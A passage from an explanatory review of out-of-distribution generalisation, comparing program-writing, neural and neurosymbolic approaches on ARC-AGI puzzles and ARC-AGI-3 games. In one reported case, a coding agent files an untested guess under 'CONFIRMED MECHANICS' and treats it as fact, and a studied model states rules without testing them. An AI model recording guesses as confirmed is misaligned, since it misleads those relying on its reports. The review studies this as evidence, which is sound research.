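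The choice of training programs mattered more. A model whose examples were spread evenly over behaviours got 30.5 percent right on tests chosen the same way but only about 10 percent on other tests. When the examples covered both behaviours and structures, the model got about 19 percent on every test. Larger models did better, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power. These were small networks that wrote each program without intermediate reasoning, so the percentages don't show what current coding models can do.

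### Where explicit rules stay valid

*Neurosymbolic AI* combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or solvers, and its supporters have long presented it as a remedy for failures under distribution shift. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) more cautiously treat better OOD generalisation as a hypothesis. They cite a system that trained networks and rules together and did better than purely neural ones on longer sums and taller Towers of Hanoi. They write that how much the rules help depends on whether the encoded knowledge is still valid in the new setting.

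A rule generalises only to cases where it still holds. A system with a built-in rule to carry at ten can add decimal numbers of any length. In base 9, the same rule gives a wrong answer every time a column reaches nine, so it errs more consistently than a network would. Similarly, the steering rule transfers to new tracks because keeping near the middle is sensible on all of them, but it would work poorly on a road with oncoming traffic.

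The terms in a rule also have to refer to the right things. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. The network that reads the camera image may learn a shortcut and label pedestrians as red lights, since the car stops either way and training never penalises the confusion. If developers reuse the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians even though its rules are correct and it follows them.

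### Running, checking and finding a program

Code has advantages that don't depend on the disputed benchmarks. It can meet Rocha and colleagues' exactness criterion, even over a million steps. People can also inspect it. Verma and colleagues proved that their acceleration program never changes its output by more than a set amount while the engine speed is nearly steady. No tool available then could have checked their network in a reasonable time. Trivedi and colleagues asked non-experts to improve LEAPS's weaker programs, and three edits raised the reward by 97 percent on average.

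However, a proof covers only the property someone thought to state. Verma and colleagues also proved that the steering command stays below 101.08, but that bound is useless in practice because the simulator already limits commands to far smaller values.

None of this helps to find the program. Verma and colleagues' search worked only within a human-written template that already contained the three kinds of term in the steering rule. Without the template, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap. When the search had no trained network to imitate, it found a program that took twice as long per lap on the easier track, and none for the harder one. The programs that lasted longer than the network on new tracks were therefore found partly with that network's help.

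Learned guidance doesn't always help. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) found in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* that a simple search through the programs themselves did better than a search through the space LEAPS had learned. In the formula experiments, too, PySR's search continued to work where the pretrained models failed.

Search can make up for an unreliable program writer if a good test can check the proposed programs, as in systems that write many programs for a grid puzzle and keep those that reproduce the worked examples. But a test on familiar data, like a training loss, can miss errors that appear only on unfamiliar data. For example, E2E's formula for the electric force would pass any test that used only small charges and weak fields and allowed a small error.

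## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: inferring the rule of a grid puzzle

ARC-AGI is the best-known test for systems that propose programs and check them on worked examples. François Chollet introduced it in 2019 as a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, the winning competition score rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in December 2026. Agents that write explicit programs have done very well, but networks that predict the answer directly have also solved many puzzles. It is still unclear how much of the recent progress depends on writing programs.

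### Why Chollet wanted unfamiliar tasks

Developers can get a high score on a fixed task by supplying enough training data or building in enough of their own knowledge. Chollet therefore thought such scores reveal little about intelligence, which *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines as efficiency at acquiring new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and both solve half of a set of new puzzles, but one practised on 400 puzzles and the other on 400,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

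Stored solutions are of little use on a task with a new rule. The solver has to assemble a new procedure from parts it already has, such as finding objects, counting them or reflecting a shape. Chollet therefore recommended research on *program synthesis*, the automatic construction of programs. This last step is the weak one, because even if a new task requires a new procedure, a network might assemble that procedure in its weights or internal activity without writing any code.

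### The puzzles and the hidden test sets

Each puzzle has at least one test input and two or more example pairs, usually three, each with an input grid and an output grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The solver gets two attempts to produce the test output and must get every cell right. The puzzles assume only knowledge that children usually have by the age of four, for instance about objects and small numbers.

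ARC-AGI-2 has three test sets of 120 puzzles each, which Chollet and colleagues and *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describe:

| Test set | Who has access to the puzzles | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public evaluation | Everyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | The organisers, and AI companies whose models they test | Leaderboards, including the one shown during a contest |
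| Private | The organisers only | Final contest results |

The names are confusing because the "public leaderboard" on Kaggle, the website that hosts the contests, uses the semi-private puzzles. The sets are also small, so a score near 10 or 90 percent on 120 puzzles has a standard error of almost 3 points. Guillermo Barbadillo has 11.94 percent on one list of 2025 scores from ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the contests, but 6.53 percent on the final list for the private set. Chance could explain much of that difference.

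Every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two ordinary people, which is why humans are often said to score 100 percent. The average person in the same study scored 60 percent, according to Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*.

### One puzzle solved in two ways

Here is a puzzle much smaller than most. Each grid has three rows, separated by slashes, and each number stands for a colour, such as 0 for black and 3 for green.

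| | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | 200 / 020 / 000 | 030 / 003 / 000 |
| Example 2 | 000 / 501 / 050 | 000 / 030 / 003 |
| Test | 700 / 770 / 007 | ? |

*Induction* first finds an explicit rule and then applies it. A program for this puzzle needs three lines:

1. In every row, delete the last number and put a 0 at the front.
2. Replace every number except 0 with 3.
3. Return the grid.

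It reproduces both example outputs and gives 030 / 033 / 000 for the test input. The examples also rule out some wrong programs. For instance, a program that moves the last number of each row to the front, instead of deleting it, passes Example 1 but fails Example 2, where it turns the middle row into 330.

*Transduction* predicts the output without stating a rule. A network receives all five known grids as a string of numbers and writes the nine numbers of the missing grid, one after another. It always produces an answer, but it doesn't produce a program that can be checked against the examples. Large grids are also hard to get entirely right because small error rates compound, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. With an independent 0.1 percent chance of error per cell, a network would solve only 41 percent of 900-cell grids.

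### The same network trained for both

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared the two approaches by training copies of one pretrained 8-billion-parameter language model on the same practice puzzles. They trained some copies to write Python programs and others to write output grids. To make the puzzles, they wrote 100 programs by hand. Each program solved one published training puzzle and could generate new inputs for it. A larger language model then altered and recombined these programs into 100,000 new ones.

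The two kinds of copy had similar scores but mostly solved different puzzles. Copies of the same kind with different random seeds tended to solve the same puzzles, so the difference was not an accident of training. Programs were better for counting and for rules that combine several ideas, while direct prediction was better for rough visual judgements that are awkward to express in code, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical.

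Li and colleagues also combined the approaches in a system that used a program if it found one that fitted all the examples, and otherwise used the direct prediction. The table gives the percentage of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles solved.

| Version and test set | Induction | Transduction | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched training data, public evaluation set | 18.8 | 15.3 | 26.5 |
| Largest version, public evaluation set | 38.0 | 43.0 | 56.8 |
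| Reduced version, public evaluation set | 14.0 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Reduced version, private set | 4.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 |

The largest version tried 20,000 programs for each puzzle. The reduced version, which had to run on the contest's hardware, tried only a few hundred, and induction's score fell by more than half. The program-writing model seldom found the rule on its first attempt, so much of its success came from proposing many programs and discarding those that did not fit the examples. About 9 percent of the programs that fitted every example still gave the wrong test output.

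These results are evidence against the view that solving new puzzles requires writing explicit programs, because the network that predicted answers directly solved many puzzles that the program-writing network could not. They are weaker evidence on whether solving them requires algorithmic representations, because the direct predictor learned from grids produced by Python programs and may have computed something similar internally. Comparing the two networks' answers, as Li and colleagues did, cannot show whether it did.

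### Training on the puzzle itself

The direct predictor in the largest version also used *test-time training*, which updates a network's weights on the puzzle's own examples before it answers. For the puzzle above, a system could hide the output of Example 2 and train the network to predict it from Example 1, then do the reverse. It could create more exercises by rotating all the grids or swapping their colours. Test-time training raised the score of Li and colleagues' direct predictor from 29.1 to 39.3 percent, without any change to its earlier training.

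Some networks solve some ARC puzzles without pretraining. ARC Prize (2025) gave its first-place paper award to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, fewer than a thousandth of the number in Li and colleagues' model. It drafts an answer and revises it up to 16 times, using a set of internal numbers that it also updates. It scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

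CompressARC, which won the third paper award, has only 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle by adjusting its weights rather than by trying out programs. Listing the two example outputs above cell by cell takes 18 numbers, whereas "shift right and colour green" is shorter and also determines the missing output. CompressARC solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each on an ordinary graphics card, and about 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

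In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports that a small transformer achieved similar scores of 44 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde trained it from scratch on the published puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. The results from all three networks are evidence against the idea that inferring rules requires either a huge store of knowledge or an outside symbolic system. But their scores fell by a factor of five or six on ARC-AGI-2, whose rules typically require more steps.

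### New combinations under controlled conditions

Hardly anyone knows exactly how the hidden puzzles differ from a large model's training data. Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, avoided this problem by generating all the puzzles. The 14 training tasks used operations such as flipping a grid, shifting it by one cell and colouring it green. The seven test tasks, including the puzzle worked above, combined the same operations in new ways.

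Ouellette's program writer, GridCoder 2, uses *execution-guided synthesis*. A small transformer proposes one instruction at a time, the computer runs it, and the transformer receives the resulting grid before proposing the next instruction. If a series of instructions does not produce the required output, a search goes back and tries others. With three minutes per puzzle, GridCoder 2 solved 80 percent of the test puzzles. When Ouellette removed the search and used only the transformer's first choice at each step, it solved 10 percent.

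The rival method was test-time training of a small language model that predicts grids directly. It also solved 10 percent when it started from random weights. Restoring parts of the original contest system gave very different results:

| Language model | Extra rotated and flipped puzzles | Test-time training | Solved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | No | Yes | 10 |
| From scratch | Yes | Yes | 36 |
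| Pretrained | Yes | No | 50 |
| Pretrained | Yes | Yes | 90 |

Some of the extra puzzles were examples of a supposedly new task, because flipping both grids of a "shift right" puzzle turns it into a "shift left" puzzle. Success on "shift left" rose from 0 to 90 percent. Ouellette found no good evidence that test-time training teaches a model new kinds of task, and concludes that it mostly draws out what the model has already learned.

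That conclusion fits the table, but the experiment put the direct predictor at a disadvantage. As with SCAN, there were few training tasks, so training did little to make the network combine operations freely. GridCoder 2 had a programming language designed for such grids, and it trained on solutions already divided into steps. Even an extended version of this language could express only 18 of the real ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of them, about 1.5 percent of the training set.

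GridCoder 2 also found some solutions that were shorter than Ouellette's own. One shifted a grid to the right without clearing the left-hand column, because that column was already empty. Ouellette presents this as an innovation, but it shows that an explicit program can also rely on a shortcut. The program is wrong as a general rule for shifting, since it would leave stray cells behind on a grid with something in that column.

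A network can also pass a test of new combinations without having the structure the test is meant to detect. In *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) trained networks to move a coloured shape across a grid, using four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and direction. On the combination least like those in training, three standard architectures never produced a correct grid, but a network built to copy whole rows and columns got every grid right.

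Dimitriadis and Samothrakis examined where this network copied each cell from and found a complicated pattern instead of separate, reusable features for shape and movement. The network still generalised under one kind of shift, so it is a small counterexample to the strict mechanism claim. However, it failed to generalise when the task was to rotate the shapes, which suggests that such success may not extend far.

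### From 20 to 91 percent

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this approach dominated for the next three years. In 2024, test-time training raised the best contest score to 53.5 percent. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that all the top teams in 2024 adapted their systems to each puzzle in some way.

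In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to write long chains of reasoning, reached human-level performance on ARC-AGI-1. *MADIL* (2025) notes that o3's more powerful setting cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. That cost matters under Chollet's definition because people solve the same puzzles with very little effort. About a year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent for about 12 dollars per puzzle, according to Vahdati and colleagues.

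Scores fell again when ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. That year's contest winner, NVARC, reached 24.03 percent on the private set with test-time training and many synthetic puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues compared 82 approaches and found that symbolic, neural and mixed systems all did two to three times worse on the second version than on the first. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. But harder puzzles would lower scores in any case, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6 percent on the main leaderboard, at about 14 dollars per puzzle.

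The contests allow far less computing power and no internet access. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a target of 85 percent on the private set for 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams exceeded it and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. Neither article explains how Chen's system works. Faisal attributes the year's progress in general to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but that explanation is too vague to tell whether the winning score supports or undermines Chollet's argument.

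Other entries are easier to classify, though their scores come from different test sets.

| System | Approach | ARC-AGI-2 test set | Score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frieder's agents | Pretrained language model writes and tests programs | Semi-private (public leaderboard) | 87.22 |
| Network with 76 million parameters | Trained from scratch | Semi-private (public leaderboard) | 35.69 |
| NVARC, 2025 | Pretrained language model with test-time training | Private | 24.03 |
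| AlexNot | Symbolic search without a neural network | Public evaluation | 13.33 |

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes several agents that write and test programs for the same puzzle in separate workspaces. Another agent then inspects their solutions and can revise the output grids. The agents use an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters. Frieder compressed it to fit the contest's hardware and, for one of the two final entries, trained it further with reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that the score came from many design and training choices together.

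The gap between 87.22 and 35.69 percent is a poor measure of what programs contribute because, although both systems were scored on the same leaderboard, Frieder started from a model more than 2,000 times larger, with broad pretraining that included code. The small network's score is still impressive, since it is well above that of NVARC, which used a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters a year earlier.

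AlexNot, from Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, is the purest example of the symbolic approach. It searches for programs that describe a puzzle's examples as briefly as possible. It takes 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor, and every step is readable. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public puzzles, or 13.33 percent. Case and Danger also combined it with NVARC, and the combination scored 31.53 percent on the Kaggle leaderboard. This suggests that the two systems solve partly different puzzles, as Li and colleagues' networks did. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because NVARC's own score of 24.03 percent comes from the private set.

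### How new the hidden puzzles are

All these scores are evidence of OOD generalisation only to the extent that the hidden puzzles differ from what the systems learned from. The largest version of Li and colleagues' system was trained on 400,000 synthetic puzzles, which seems contrary to the spirit of a test of learning from few examples. They reply that the real training data were the 160 programs they had written by hand, and that everything else was computation based on those. This fairly describes how much human work the method needs. But they had written 60 of these programs specifically for training puzzles that were difficult for earlier versions, so human experts had chosen which ideas the network was trained on.

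Adding more hand-written programs soon stopped helping, but adding more recombinations of them continued to help. Li and colleagues suspect that the first hundred or so programs covered most of the important concepts. Vakde likewise says that the public training puzzles contain every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. If so, the hidden puzzles mostly test new combinations of familiar concepts, which is a smaller distribution shift than a task unlike anything seen before.

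Large commercial models also seem to have been trained on material about the benchmark. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the benchmark's colours for those numbers. Its training data must have contained a good deal of material about ARC.

Knowing the colour code does not reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle, so this is not evidence that the model had memorised answers. ARC Prize worries instead that the hidden puzzles may resemble the public ones so closely that a model trained extensively on the public ones is working near its training distribution, even though each hidden rule is new to it. The organisers believe that this has raised scores on both versions but cannot determine by how much. As with CLIP and sketches, settling the question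 would require retraining the model without the relevant data, which is not feasible for outsiders.

A correct grid is also limited evidence that a system has found the rule, because most puzzles have only one test input. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore examines whether systems that do well on ARC-AGI-1 have learned each rule as a skill they can reuse in closely related problems. This is easy to check for a system that writes programs, by running its program on more grids.

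### Removing only the programs

Some results that appear to favour programs were also obtained with more computation. Poetiq, a company, built a *harness* (software that controls what a model can see and run) for Gemini 3 Pro. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the harness has a model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, corrects errors and combines several independent attempts. Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31 to 54 percent with the harness, but the cost per puzzle rose from 0.81 to 31 dollars. Spending 38 times as much on longer reasoning or on voting between predicted grids might also have raised the score.

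Researchers also disagree about what counts as a program. Chollet and colleagues describe a written chain of thought as a program in natural language, and the weights of a network after test-time training as a program for one task. Under this broad definition, every system that adapts to a puzzle constructs a program, so no result on ARC could count against Chollet's argument. The argument is testable if "program" means an explicit rule that someone else could run on other grids.

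Ouellette removed the search from a program-writing system, and Li and colleagues compared programs with predictions in a model that is small by current standards. Neither experiment shows what explicit programs contribute to a system that solves nearly 90 percent of ARC-AGI-2. To find out, researchers could have Frieder's agents write output grids instead of code, while keeping the language model, computing time and number of attempts the same. The model would also need as much training in predicting grids as it had in writing programs, because otherwise a lower score might only reflect less training.

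## ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small computer games without instructions. The player must find out by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning, whereas an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives the solver a fixed set of examples. The best AI models scored below 1 percent at release. By December, one model had scored 100 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from move to move. Many of the agents wrote down a game's rules as they learned them, so researchers can read some of the causal models they used.

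### The games and the score

Each game is played on a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55, one for testing commercial models and one for the annual contest. ARC Prize tested each game on ten people and kept only games that at least two of them completed.

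The score depends on how few actions an agent needs:

level score = (actions a typical person needed / actions the agent needed)²

The typical person is roughly the median among those who completed the level on their first attempt. An agent that needs twice as many actions as this person scores 25 percent on the level, and the score is capped slightly above 100 percent. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 1/3. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games, so 100 percent is a demanding standard.

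### Experiments that cost moves

Suppose a game shows a blue block, a white cell three squares above it, and a closed gate. The agent presses "up" three times, the block reaches the white cell, and the gate opens. The gate may have opened because the block is on the white cell, because three turns have passed, or because the agent pressed "up" three times. A recording of these moves fits all three rules, just as the barometer log fitted more than one causal graph.

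A player can tell which rule is correct by resetting the level and pressing left, up, up, up, right. If the gate is still closed after the third move, the number of turns is not the cause. If it is still closed after the fourth, the number of "up" presses is not the cause either. If it then opens when the block moves right onto the white cell, only the first rule remains.

Each of these moves is an intervention, so ARC-AGI-3 tests causal learning more directly than puzzles with fixed examples. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns what a robust agent must already know about interventions, while these games test how efficiently an agent can learn it.

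The experiment takes six actions, including the reset. If a typical person completes the level in 12 actions and the agent needs 18, its level score is 44 percent. On the first of five levels, that shortfall loses the agent less than 4 percent of the game's total score. Taking a false rule into the last level could lose it much more, so the scoring favours agents that experiment early.

### From below 1 percent to 100

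Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score when ARC-AGI-3 was released, at 0.5 percent. ARC Prize then examined 160 records of play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises three kinds of error from that analysis. Some agents noticed what an action did but did not infer a correct general rule from it. Some applied ideas from a familiar game that did not fit the new one. Others completed an early level without learning a rule that worked on later ones. For example, an agent might complete a level while wrongly believing that a gate always opens after three turns.

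In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, or about 40 grids. The model kept its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and its written output fell to a sixth of what it had been.

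ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. One, the standard harness, carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other, the provider's adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and summarises long records. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider's adapter (%) |
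| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

### Where the model keeps what it has learned

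A model's weights do not change during these games, so it must either get what it has learned about a game from the text that the harness carries forward or work it out again from the record of moves. The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores suggests that its notes omit much of what its reasoning contained. But the two harnesses also handle long records differently, which may explain part of the gap.

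Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent at every level from medium upwards. Longer thinking on each turn can partly replace earlier thoughts that the harness has deleted, but it adds little when the harness keeps them.

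A low score with the standard harness is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot learn causal rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn's distinction between a system's knowledge and its memory capacity also applies here.

Researchers also disagree about whether models score low because they misperceive the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception is not what limits scores, because Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0 to 97.1 percent when it used a harness from Duke University. But that harness lets the model process past grids with Python code, which may help it identify objects as well as reason about them. On another game, the model scored 0 with and without the harness.

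### Rules written during play

ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". It expressed their mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. For the gate game, notes of this kind might look like this (an invented example):

- U, D, L, R: move B one cell (checked)
- B on W → G open (checked)
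- bar at top = moves left (assumed)

The second line does not specify where the block B and the white cell W are, so unlike "press up three times", it still applies when the next level puts them somewhere else.

The labels "checked" and "assumed" come from *Kepler* (2026), which describes an agent that keeps such notes and also writes the game as a program. One part of the program finds the objects in a grid, and another predicts the next grid from the current one and an action. The agent can replay its recorded moves through the program to look for wrong predictions, and it can test plans in the program without taking any actions in the real game.

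*Memento 3* (2026) also has an agent revise a rulebook and a program during play. The record of moves rules out every model it contradicts but does not change the relative odds of the others. After three presses of "up", for instance, all three explanations of the gate remain possible, and the agent's preference among them depends on the odds it gave them beforehand.

Frieder's agents test hypotheses with short batches of actions, so they waste only a few moves on a wrong rule. They save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, which remain available when the model's working memory fills up. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games. The agents ran on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, which won the contest, scored 72.56 percent.

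An agent can write down a rule without testing it. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent inferred from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves. It listed this under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as fact from then on. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) studied a compressed version of the language model that Frieder used, and found that the model states rules without testing them. Agents that write down rules can therefore fail as well as succeed, and only experiments can show how much the written rules help.

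### Removing the program, but not the rules

On one game level, *Schema* (2026) compared an agent that writes programs with one that records its rules in prose. The prose agent repeatedly reconsidered how the pieces connect and needed 1,219 actions. The program-writing agent used a program to list the possible arrangements and needed 279. Under the scoring formula, the program-writing agent's score for the level is about 19 times as high, unless it reaches the cap.

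Rodionov ran a broader comparison of four versions of the agent on all 25 public games. All four had to describe the game's rules in text. The second also had to maintain a program that modelled the game, and the third received regular prompts to simplify its model. The fourth had to check its program by replaying every recorded move and comparing the predicted grid with the real one, cell by cell. The table gives the scores in percent.

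| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Text and program | With simplification | With replay checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The requirement to write a program lowered the score in three of the four rows. The version with replay checks scored best in every row, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the text version, by Rodionov's measure. Rodionov ran each combination only once per game, and results on single games varied widely. On one game, the version with replay checks scored between 48 and 100 percent in the three weaker settings and under 5 percent in the strongest. Differences of a few points in the table may therefore be due to chance, but the improvement from the first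 row to the last is too large and consistent to be explained that way.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed all 183 public levels and scored 96.0 percent, compared with 98.8 percent for the version with replay checks. The same model had scored 13.3 percent on these games in the official harness. A maintained program is evidently not necessary for success on the public games. However, the text version could still run short pieces of Python at any time, so the follow-up did not test whether the model could succeed without code.

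None of these experiments removed the written rules altogether. OpenAI's comparison comes closest. The model scored about a third as much when the harness deleted its reasoning, but the harness also deleted old moves and everything else in the reasoning. A more precise experiment would delete only the rules from an agent's notes and keep the record of moves. Researchers could also replace a true rule with a false one and see whether the agent's next moves follow it, as Li and colleagues did when they edited Othello-GPT's internal board. If the agent ignored the change, the written rule would not be guiding its play.

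A system can have some success without explicit rules. An image network won a small preview contest in 2025. It learned which actions would change the screen, then explored widely, and scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. Such a low score is only weak evidence against the mechanism claim, which concerns systems that generalise widely.

The evidence favours the mechanism claim but does not prove that explicit rules are necessary. A model might work out a rule from the recorded moves on each turn and hold it in its internal activity without writing it down.

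Astra's results count more clearly against the training claim. Its developers trained it as a general-purpose model, and ARC Prize gave it no tools and no symbolic system for representing games, though a model may use its own tools behind a company's interface. The coding agents are weaker evidence because they had Python and people had told them how to investigate. *Kepler*'s instructions, for example, present each game as a problem in experimental physics. Astra's success does not show that pretraining alone is enough, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also credits reinforcement learning.

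### How new the hidden games were

ARC Prize designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, with limited overlap in mechanics. It also checked that they differ from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of their separate solutions.

The results on public games are harder to interpret because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after these games and may have been trained on descriptions of them. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the agents and blocked general internet access, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance.

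Even if the test games are secret, a company can generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting, and the official leaderboard is meant to discount it. But ARC Prize cannot inspect companies' training data, so it cannot rule out such training for the top-ranked models.

Such practice would resemble Lake and Baroni's training on a long series of small grammars. A model would learn how such games tend to work and how to investigate them, but it would still have to discover each hidden game's rules during play. A high score would be evidence that the model can generalise to new rules within a familiar kind of game, but much weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of task. The case against the training claim would hardly change, because the model would still have learned to find and use causal rules through training,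 without a built-in symbolic system.
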